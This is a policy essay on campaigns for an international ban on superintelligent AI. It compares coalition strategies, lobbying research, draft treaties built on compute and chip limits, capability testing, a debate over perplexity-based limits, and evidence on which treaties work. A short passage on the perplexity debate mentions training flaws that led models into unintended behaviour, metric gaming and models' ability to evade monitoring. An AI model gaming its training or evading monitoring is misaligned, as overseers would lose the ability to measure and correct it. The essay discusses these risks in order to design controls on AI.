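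Joining extinction risk with other issues has a practical advantage. Extinction is a forecast, so it has no victims who can testify, but a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot can describe the harm to a legislator. A trade union can bring members in many electoral districts. Keck and Sikkink's finding about bodily harm and short causal chains supports joining the issues.

Supporters of a single-issue campaign reply that the remedies differ even if the companies are the same. A government could protect children by restricting chatbots and protect workers through labour law without slowing the development of superintelligence. It could then claim, with some justification, to have acted on most of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Some people concerned with extinction risk also fear that general hostility to AI would lead to restrictions on useful medical or scientific systems but not on the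 most dangerous research. ControlAI tries to prevent this in its British statement, which praises specialised AI for its contribution to science and medicine before warning about superintelligence.

Tyler Johnston, who had worked on animal welfare campaigns, raised a related problem in a comment on Harris's article. Food companies readily promised to care about animals but resisted standards that someone could check, and he expected AI companies to do the same. He also described how campaigners who did not yet know which chicken breeds suffered least still made a precise demand, by asking companies to commit to whatever breeds a named certifier approved after its research. An AI campaign could similarly name who will judge a system's safety before anyone has agreed on the test.

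Johnston doubted that the rest of the animal welfare model would transfer to AI. A food company gives in when a campaign costs it more than switching to cage-free eggs would, and the cost of switching is limited. A company that believes AI will transform the economy may see no limit to the cost of falling behind.

Advocates of single-issue campaigns also worry about partisan allies. In the United States, the best-known bill to ban superintelligence comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Both are on the left, and the bill would also create a new cabinet-level agency. Republicans who dislike superintelligence may dislike the sponsors and the agency more. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a parallel bill in Britain, where supporters have tried harder to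 cross party lines.

Harris proposed dividing the work, with expert groups, pressure groups and protesters each keeping to their own role, because radical groups can make moderate ones look more acceptable. In practice, many organisations already combine narrow campaigns with support for broader ones. PauseAI and ControlAI, for example, run their own narrow campaigns and have also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

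### What ControlAI's narrow campaign achieved

ControlAI's work in Britain is the best-documented test of the single-issue approach in AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares that work with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

ControlAI began in December 2024 with no contacts in parliament. By May 2026 about three staff members had held more than 160 meetings and persuaded 125 politicians to sign the statement. Nearly half of those who did not already support it signed after a meeting. Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign, won the support of 246 members of parliament and peers, but this took five and a half years.

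Counting only members of the House of Commons makes the comparison less favourable to ControlAI. Thirty-two of its signatories sat in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament, and about half of the other 93 sat in the unelected House of Lords. That leaves fewer than fifty from the Commons in sixteen months. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87 in about a year, but it had a much more familiar cause, a sympathetic press and well-connected leaders.

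Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, is more relevant to the dispute over alliances because it won its law with both a wide coalition and a definite demand. More than 100 organisations called for a binding national climate law, which no country had at the time. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. The British government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, though, and most people in politics already accepted that climate change was a problem.

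A campaign that recruits allies from one party also risks losing many of them when that party loses an election. The Conservative Environment Network, for example, had more than 130 Conservative MPs at its peak and 49 after the party lost the 2024 election.

ControlAI's demand has since become more precise. It drafted a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and start talks on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers from several parties, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. The government answered that the bill was not the right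 approach.

So the firmer demand kept much of the support that the looser statement had won in the two houses, though not necessarily from the same people. But ControlAI lacked access to ministers. By lgonza's count, from late 2024 to the end of 2025 ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. A wider alliance might have gained more access, since large unions and charities deal with ministers regularly.

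### What research on lobbying found

Political scientists have examined whether diverse coalitions win, mostly in national politics. In *When Diversity Works* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2019), Wiebke Marie Junk studied coalitions that lobbied on 50 policy issues in five European countries. She asked whether coalitions that united different kinds of interests, such as businesses and citizens' groups, got the policy they wanted more often than coalitions of similar members.

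Diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed than coalitions of similar groups on prominent issues, but less likely on obscure ones. Junk's explanation is that diversity signals broad support to politicians, but members with different interests find it harder to cooperate and may leave the work to each other. When the public is watching, politicians pay more attention to the signal, and members have more reason to contribute.

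Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) also found an advantage in diversity when he examined lobbying on thousands of bills in the US Congress. Committees were more likely to consider a bill when its supporters represented a wide range of interests, and the number of supporters mattered much less. On that evidence, a coalition gains more by adding one teachers' union than by adding ten more AI safety groups.

AI is now a prominent issue, so Junk's result suggests that a wide alliance is better for the public part of a campaign. Treaty drafting attracts less attention, and a small group that agrees on the details may do better at that stage. Earlier campaigns fit this pattern only roughly. A few experts quietly won the laser ban, and a wide, well-publicised network won the landmine ban, but hostile governments stopped other wide campaigns on small arms and autonomous weapons.

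Those failures point to the main limit on applying such research to treaties. A diverse coalition impresses politicians because its members vote. An American teachers' union can worry a senator, but it has no influence over Russian or Chinese delegates. The studies also measure success on individual issues within one political system, whereas a treaty needs many governments to accept the same text. Neither study is an experiment, and groups with different interests may come together more readily when they already expect to win, which would make diversity look more effective than it is.

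Findings from domestic politics apply best to ratification. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, which in practice requires votes from both parties. An alliance that includes Christian conservatives as well as trade unions could help win those votes, even if it had no influence on the negotiations.

### How far the public already agrees

The polls that campaigners cite show large majorities on their side. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the October 2025 statement came with a poll in which 64 per cent agreed with its demand and 5 per cent preferred the status quo. In a survey of American voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, respondents preferred human control of AI to fast, lightly regulated development by eight to one. The majority included 89 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 73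 per cent of Donald Trump voters.

The campaigns' organisers published both polls, and the choice offered in the second favours their side. Few people will choose speed over human control when the question does not mention the drawbacks of control. Neither poll shows how many people would still want a limit if it slowed medical progress, or if China had not accepted it.

Even allowing generously for the wording, the agreement across parties is striking. Opinion on AI in general is much more divided. In a 2025 NBC News poll cited by People Matters, 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to improve their lives and 42 per cent expected it to make them worse. A campaign against superintelligence can therefore appeal to many people who like the AI they use and would not support a campaign against AI in general.

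A wide alliance is also less useful as proof of public support if most voters in both parties already favour limits. The campaigns then need partners who can turn a mild preference into pressure on a government, as the letter-writers of the Big Ask did.

### The demand that members would have to share

AI campaigners share no single demand like the total ban that every member of the landmine campaign repeated. The closest is a ban on superintelligence until people can show that it is safe, which appears in the October statement and in the British and American bills. The unions and religious groups behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration have endorsed a version of it, but only as one of 33 principles. The red lines call does not commit its signatories to such a ban, and the moratorium covers frontier models that companies are already selling.

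The tobacco campaign had no single demand either, but it had WHO's draft to work on. Campaigners for limits on superintelligence have no official draft from a government or international body. When leaders at the UN called for coordination on AI in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement* but wanted practical solutions. Without a common text, the AI groups look more like the small arms network.

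The AI groups do have an advantage over that network, which could not ask for a total ban on guns. Hardly any of their members would lose something they now use if governments banned superintelligence. A teachers' union could support the ban and continue its own work on classroom chatbots, much as medical and refugee groups continued their own work while supporting the landmine ban.

Those groups, however, had all dealt with mines in their own work and could testify about them. The actors' union can testify about digital copies of performers, and parents' groups about chatbots. But they depend on scientists' warnings about superintelligence, which does not yet exist, and they may set that issue aside when a government offers them a good law on the harm they know.

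## Writing a limit on AI precisely enough to be law

A government that hears a call to ban superintelligence can fairly ask what the treaty would say. Supporters answer that states have often agreed on a goal first and worked out the rules while negotiating. Neither side knows beforehand what the other will give up, so a complete scheme written in advance seldom survives. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed different plans for international control of atomic energy, and neither was adopted. States later reached agreement in pieces, with a ban on most nuclear tests in 1963, the NPT in 1968 and limits on missiles in 1972. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even the NPT left each member to settle the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy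 Agency.

This reply assumes that governments share a goal. WHO's members agreed in 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, but they wanted different things from it, such as fairer access to vaccines and stronger supply chains. The text they adopted in 2025 contains few firm commitments. A ban on superintelligence has a clearer purpose than the pandemic treaty.

The reply is a good reason to start talks, but to finish them, governments would have to agree on a limit they can measure. The nuclear treaties limited things that governments could already count, such as tests and missiles. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and nobody can inspect a data centre and tell whether the system in training there will be superintelligent. A government cannot judge what it would give up under a ban if it doesn't know which projects it would have to stop, and it has little reason to trust a rival's promise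 that no inspector could check.

### Three drafts

Several people have tried to draft such a text, and most of their drafts rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation used in training or available in one place. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Training a leading model takes more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) FLOP.

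*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban any civilian or military AI system above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would have to regulate developers above 10^21 FLOP, for instance through outside audits. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any size. States would report their own large concentrations of advanced chips, but the draft leaves them to negotiate the creation of an agency to verify the reports.

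Two details show how hard this drafting is. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, but Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, some of which anyone can download. The draft also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that its run contained hardly any FLOP.

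Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals of the previous two years and recommended a conditional treaty. It would allow development above a threshold as long as the model passed its audits. They left the threshold's value to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, which would also revise it and examine models during training. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

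The proposal combines a loose rule with a strong interpreter, as Abbott and colleagues recommend for uncertain subjects. But the interpreter would be a network of national bodies, and the proposal has no rule for cases where an American institute and a Chinese one disagree about a model. When the paper appeared, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

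Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft therefore aims to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. A developer planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP would have to hand over its code, show its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing.

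| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Training computation; human-level AI at any size | Models above a threshold that fail an audit | Training computation, groups of chips, AI research |
| **Number** | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation above 10^21 | None; the institutes choose it | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models; approval above 10^22 |
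| **Who checks** | States report on themselves until an agency exists | AI safety institutes; accredited private auditors for security and management | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body |
| **What changes the limit** | A yearly conference in Geneva, later the agency | The institutes' judgement | The technical body's director for 30 days, then the United States and China by consensus |

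MIRI's draft also avoids the need to test whether an AI is superintelligent. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a capability nobody could safely test. But under the next clause, any unauthorised training that breaks the draft's limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then need to establish only how large a training run was, and a developer could not defend itself by describing its intentions.

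The draft is unfinished. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave several matters, including an exact definition of an AI chip and the details of monitoring, to annexes not yet written. The campaigners who wrote the model nuclear convention did much the same with its Verification Annex.

### Computation, and why a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. Developers can estimate the computation that training will use, and that computation requires expensive chips that few companies make. A numerical limit also prevents some disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have.

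Laws already use thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Treaty proposals usually start with lower thresholds, partly because training methods keep improving.

Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *k* each year. After *n* years, a fixed threshold *T* allows a model as capable as one that would have needed *T* · *k*^*n* when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues use *k* = 3, an estimate based on the history of AI training. The table applies this rate to a threshold that stays at 10^24 FLOP.

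| Years after the start | What a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth in the starting year's terms | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leaders in August 2025 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Above the EU's threshold |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Above the 2023 US reporting threshold |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10^28 | 59,049 times the original limit |

Keeping the limit equally strict would mean lowering it to *T* / *k*^*n*. After five years the limit would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

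The result depends heavily on *k*, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. If the restrictions brought *k* down to 1.2, a fixed threshold would be equivalent to only about six times its original value after ten years. If the restrictions failed, the threshold would eventually have to drop so low that ordinary computers could reach it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

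Decision rules matter more for an AI limit than they did for the mine ban, which does not weaken if members fail to update it. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body's director can lower the threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore reverse the change by doing nothing. A treaty could instead lower the threshold every year unless members agree to suspend the cuts, so that a deadlock would tighten the limit.

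### Counting chips

A treaty can also limit how much computing power anyone may gather in one place without supervision. MIRI's draft sets the limit at the equivalent of sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. These cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, so few individuals own that many. States would have to move every larger group of chips into declared sites within 120 days and open the sites to inspectors.

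The two limits support each other. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them working perfectly would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Breaking the training ban on unsupervised chips would therefore be very slow. But efficiency gains weaken this limit too. With *k* = 3, an ability that initially took sixteen chips two years to train would take them about a week after a little over four years.

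Inspectors can count chips, just as they can count the submunitions in a shell, but the same chips can run a chatbot, forecast the weather or train a forbidden model. Inspectors must therefore also find out what the chips are doing, which armies and intelligence agencies will not want them to see. MIRI's draft allows different procedures for sensitive sites, and its commentary concedes that states may find this unfair.

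Evaders could also split up their chips. A hundred hidden groups of sixteen chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they could work together without losing speed. The draft covers this by counting chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Enforcing that rule would still require finding the chips through sales records, electricity use, customs data and informers.

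### Testing what a model can do

A limit on measured capability comes closest to what people fear. Efficiency gains would not weaken it, because a dangerous model would break the rule however little it cost to train. Regulators already limit risk directly in some industries. The US nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below one in ten thousand a year, which engineers can estimate from the failure rates of parts they understand.

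AI has no comparable method. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can significantly alter a model's score, and that testers cannot foresee every dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also summarise Luca Righetti's argument that failing a test for a dangerous skill suggests a model is safe in that respect, but passing does not prove it is dangerous, since a model that answers biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti proposes harder tests that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with an AI's help.

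Timing is an even bigger problem for a treaty. Testers can examine a model only once it exists, and by then someone may have stolen or released it. Audits during training, as in the conditional treaty, reduce this danger without removing it.

The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If regulators must show that a model is dangerous, immature tests favour the developer. Miotti instead wants developers to supply positive evidence of safety, which resembles the landmine campaign's demand that armies prove they needed mines. But few developers could meet a strict version of that standard with present methods, so it would work much like a ban.

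### Forbidding an activity

Another approach is to forbid the work that could lead to superintelligence. Of this work, researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

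This is clear as a principle, but as law it has the same weakness as "meaningful human control" over weapons. If AI agents design and run a thousand experiments in a week, and on Friday a researcher reads a two-page summary and approves the next thousand, the phrase does not settle whether the researcher is overseeing the work.

MIRI's draft goes further and restricts research by people too. It covers research on methods that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose systems, on training spread over scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay unrestricted. A division of the technical body would decide which work counts as restricted, because words like "significantly" are open to interpretation. American nuclear law provides a precedent, since it has treated some information about atomic weapons as secret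 from the moment anyone produces it since 1946. Whether the US constitution allows this remains unsettled.

Research is harder to detect than a data centre, so the draft relies on interviews, informers, auditors inside high-risk organisations and monitoring of where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That reasoning weakens as AI systems learn to do the research themselves. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not yet contribute much to creating superintelligence. They also warned that once a model can do so, a treaty has to control how people use it as well as how they train new models.

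### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 two leading companies publicly debated a different measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is four, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to three. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when the model has learned from a huge body of text but developers have not yet trained it to solve problems and follow instructions.

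Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He proposed that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the proposal on 23 November. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

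Perplexity has an advantage over computation because it measures the result of pretraining, so a more efficient algorithm does not let a company pretrain a stronger model within the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considered perplexity a much better measure than computation alone for this reason.

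Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, describes the drawbacks in detail.

- **Loss misses the later stage of training.** In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and still scored less, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
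- **Companies could game it.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able, at almost no cost.
- **It could push companies towards riskier methods.** If only pretraining had a limit, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic says it has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

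Anthropic produced the ability scores itself, but the gap between the two stages of training is real and would undermine any treaty that counted only pretraining. MIRI's draft is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts reinforcement learning as training and sets a separate cap for further work on older models. The risk of gaming is harder to address, because a company can spoil a score on purpose and leave little evidence, while inspectors can trace the electricity and chips used in a large training run.

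Kaplan suggested tracking three more things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers, but measuring them depends on the same immature tests as a limit on capability. A treaty might therefore do better to limit both computation and loss and enforce whichever limit a model reached first. The loss limit would still hold if training became more efficient, and a limit on all training computation would cover reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also have to take over the measuring, since each company now publishes its own figures.

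### Which earlier method fits

An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear ban would briefly prohibit superintelligence now and leave verification for later. It would be easy to state and to campaign for. But the nuclear negotiators could leave out a definition because everyone recognises a warhead, and they could postpone inspections because their members had no warheads to inspect. An AI treaty that included the United States and China would have neither advantage. Delay also makes verification harder, because chips spread and methods improve in the meantime. A government that shares MIRI's view that a single secretly built superintelligence could kill everyone would not accept a promise nobody could check, though a government that expects a milder danger might.

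The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, favour a framework convention like the one on tobacco because they worry that separate AI treaties would fragment the law. They recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with deadlines, and immediately creating the body that verifies compliance. These precautions are justified because the tobacco protocol took fifteen years to come into force, and with *k* = 3 a fixed compute threshold would loosen by a factor of about fourteen million in that time.

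The Council of Europe's AI convention, adopted on 17 May 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it is a framework with gaps in what it covers. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, drafted it with the United States, Japan, Israel and others. The convention requires the countries that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* traces its main gaps to the negotiations. The text exempts national security, and it lets each state choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to take other measures. The United States and its non-European allies wanted that choice, and the European Union gave way because the Americans might otherwise have left. Private organisations were kept off the drafting committee at Washington's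 request.

A state could therefore comply with the convention while its defence ministry or a company on its territory built the systems campaigners most fear. Negotiators could add a protocol on advanced AI later, but to make it work they would have to reopen both exemptions, over the opposition of the governments that had asked for them.

The cluster munition negotiators set a better example by banning a whole class of weapons and making states argue for each exclusion. MIRI's draft similarly bans all training above a numerical threshold, then allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles if the technical body considers them safe. A government that wanted to train a large model for drug discovery would have to explain why the model would not become a general one, and outside experts could test the explanation, as three specialists tested the claims for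 the M85 bomblet.

An AI treaty would have weaker evidence to rely on, because nobody can yet measure a model's safety as reliably as specialists can count unexploded bomblets in a field. Its list of exceptions would also have to stay open. Delegates in Dublin settled their five conditions in under two weeks, and those conditions have not needed revision since, whereas an AI treaty would face new kinds of models every year. Its members would have to give a permanent body the power to add exceptions, and under MIRI's draft the United States and China could each veto that body's decisions.

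## Treaties that the most powerful states do not join

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China vetoes because a limit on AI would achieve little without them. The campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons instead kept their bans strict and accepted that powerful states would stay out. Many scholars think that the more a treaty demands, the fewer states will usually join it. If they are right, campaigners will probably have to choose between a strict AI treaty and one that includes the leading AI states.

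### Why easy treaties are easily obeyed

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A treaty can be precise without being deep. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based long-range missile launchers, but the Americans were not building any more and the Soviets could finish those they had started. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is absolute, but by this measure it is shallow for most of its members, which had already renounced the weapons.

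Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had found that states obey most treaties even though few treaties punish violations. Those scholars blamed violations on unclear wording, weak administration or unforeseen changes, and recommended helping offenders instead of punishing them.

Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but thought it misleading. They imagined a school board member who has cut music funding and goes to concerts to check the effect. Orchestras in her district rehearse 75 per cent less than before, yet make as few mistakes as those in a district that kept its funding. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments seldom negotiate treaties they expect to break.

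A model of two countries with high tariffs shows why deep agreements need enforcement. Each country gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more if it cheats while the other complies. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country suspends the agreement. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In one example, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to support a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of a permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

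Their evidence came mainly from arms control and the environment. A 1979 American–Soviet agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They also noted that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty deserves less credit than the steep fall in consumption suggests. Some later arms treaties required deep cuts without providing for punishment, but they coincided with the collapse of the Soviet Union, so it is hard to say what would have happened without them. In world trade and European integration, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened over decades.

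Downs and colleagues suggested that a small group of committed states might agree on deeper rules than a large group could, and might enforce them. They wrote that they "do not know" whether states must choose between a deep treaty and one with many members.

### When members can accept different limits

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) traces the supposed trade-off to the assumption that every member must accept the same limit. Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, choose a common limit by majority vote. The sixth state's preference wins. If only the five most willing join, the third state's stricter preference wins, so the smaller treaty is deeper.

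The result changes if each state can have its own limit. Gilligan worked through an example with five states. The first proposes the treaty, and the fifth pollutes twice as much as each of the others.

| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
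| **Total** | **6** | **3.5** | **2.2** |

Including the reluctant state, state 5, makes the treaty deeper. State 5 cuts its pollution by only a third, but the others value this enough that states 2, 3 and 4 agree to cut much more than they would without state 5.

The model assumes that every invited state must accept before the treaty takes effect. Without that rule, state 5 would do best by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts, as Gilligan acknowledges. Real treaties usually enter into force without every invited state, so a state in that position can wait.

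Weapons bans set the same limit of zero for every member, so the trade-off should apply to them, and most states with large arsenals did stay out. The NPT set different duties for states with and without nuclear weapons, and all five nuclear-weapon states it recognises joined. The Montreal Protocol also allowed its members different levels of the chemicals it limited. When it entered into force, its members accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals.

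An AI treaty could try to attract the United States and China by allowing them more computing power than other members. That would help with dangers that add up across countries, as pollution does. It would help much less if a single system could cause a catastrophe, because an allowance large enough to attract them might also be enough to build that system.

### What makes states ratify

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text had certain features and counted its ratifications up to 2006, adjusting for its subject and how long it had been open to states.

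| Feature of the treaty | Associated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | No clear difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Technical or financial help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries only | 648% more |

Precise targets discouraged states from joining treaties, but inspections and penalties apparently did not. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that governments need not weaken a treaty to attract members. They acknowledged that the enforcement clauses in their sample might be too weak to deter any state. They could also study only treaties that governments had concluded, so their sample leaves out proposals that no government would accept.

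The help itself is probably not the only reason the figure for developing countries is so large, since most states are developing countries and major UN treaties often promise them support.

Timing may matter as well. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off exists when a group of states makes its first trade agreement, because the members of a larger group want more varied things. They expect no trade-off in follow-up agreements.

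### Which treaties worked

Even when states ratify and obey a treaty, it may not improve anything. In 2022, the research group that had found no effect of the tobacco treaty on cigarette consumption published a review in *PNAS* of 224 studies of treaties' effects, combining the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

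The review found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Some results were the opposite of those intended. For example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

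Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with larger effects. Treaties had smaller effects when more countries had negotiated them, perhaps because consensus among many governments weakens the text. A member of the research team told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact than those with hundreds.

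These results are discouraging for campaigners, but they do not show that security treaties fail. Some of those treaties lack good studies, and the statistical methods need an outcome counted every year, such as trade or child deaths, so they can hardly measure whether a treaty prevented a nuclear war. The result on enforcement may also partly reflect which treaties include penalties, since governments more readily accept penalties for breaking commitments they already intend to keep.

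Inspections can still be useful despite the finding on transparency, because states can punish only the violations they know about. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In Iran, an opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors confirmed that the country had broken its obligations, and UN sanctions followed. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for an end to sanctions. It began to exceed them after the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions.

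Powerful states provided the enforcement in that case and also caused the breakdown. A treaty without such states has to rely on something other than their enforcement.

### Norms without the great powers

The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change behaviour even if the strongest states reject it. He studied the landmine treaty and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In his account, such a treaty sets a public standard that its members keep repeating and build institutions around. States outside the treaty then have to justify themselves by that standard, and some change their conduct to avoid criticism.

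A state outside a treaty may hold back only because the weapon is of no use to it, so its restraint does not prove the argument that treaties influence outsiders. Stronger evidence would be what the argument predicts, that outsiders will hold back even when the weapon would be useful, or at least hide or excuse what they do. The argument would be weakened if an outsider openly took up the weapon as soon as it became useful and faced no noticeable consequences.

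The evidence since 2022 is mixed on how much these treaties restrain states. The United States announced its shipments of mines to Ukraine, and five members of the landmine treaty left when they felt threatened. However, legal trade in the mines has not recovered, and American policy still rules out long-lived mines. The evidence on the International Criminal Court is also mixed. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court's officials, which shows little deference but suggests that the court has some influence.

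Bower's argument fits peacetime and weapons of modest value best. Governments do not regard advanced AI as something of modest value.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

A small number of companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) uses an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Other countries have important laboratories, including Google DeepMind in London, but a treaty that included neither the United States nor China would cover few of the largest training runs.

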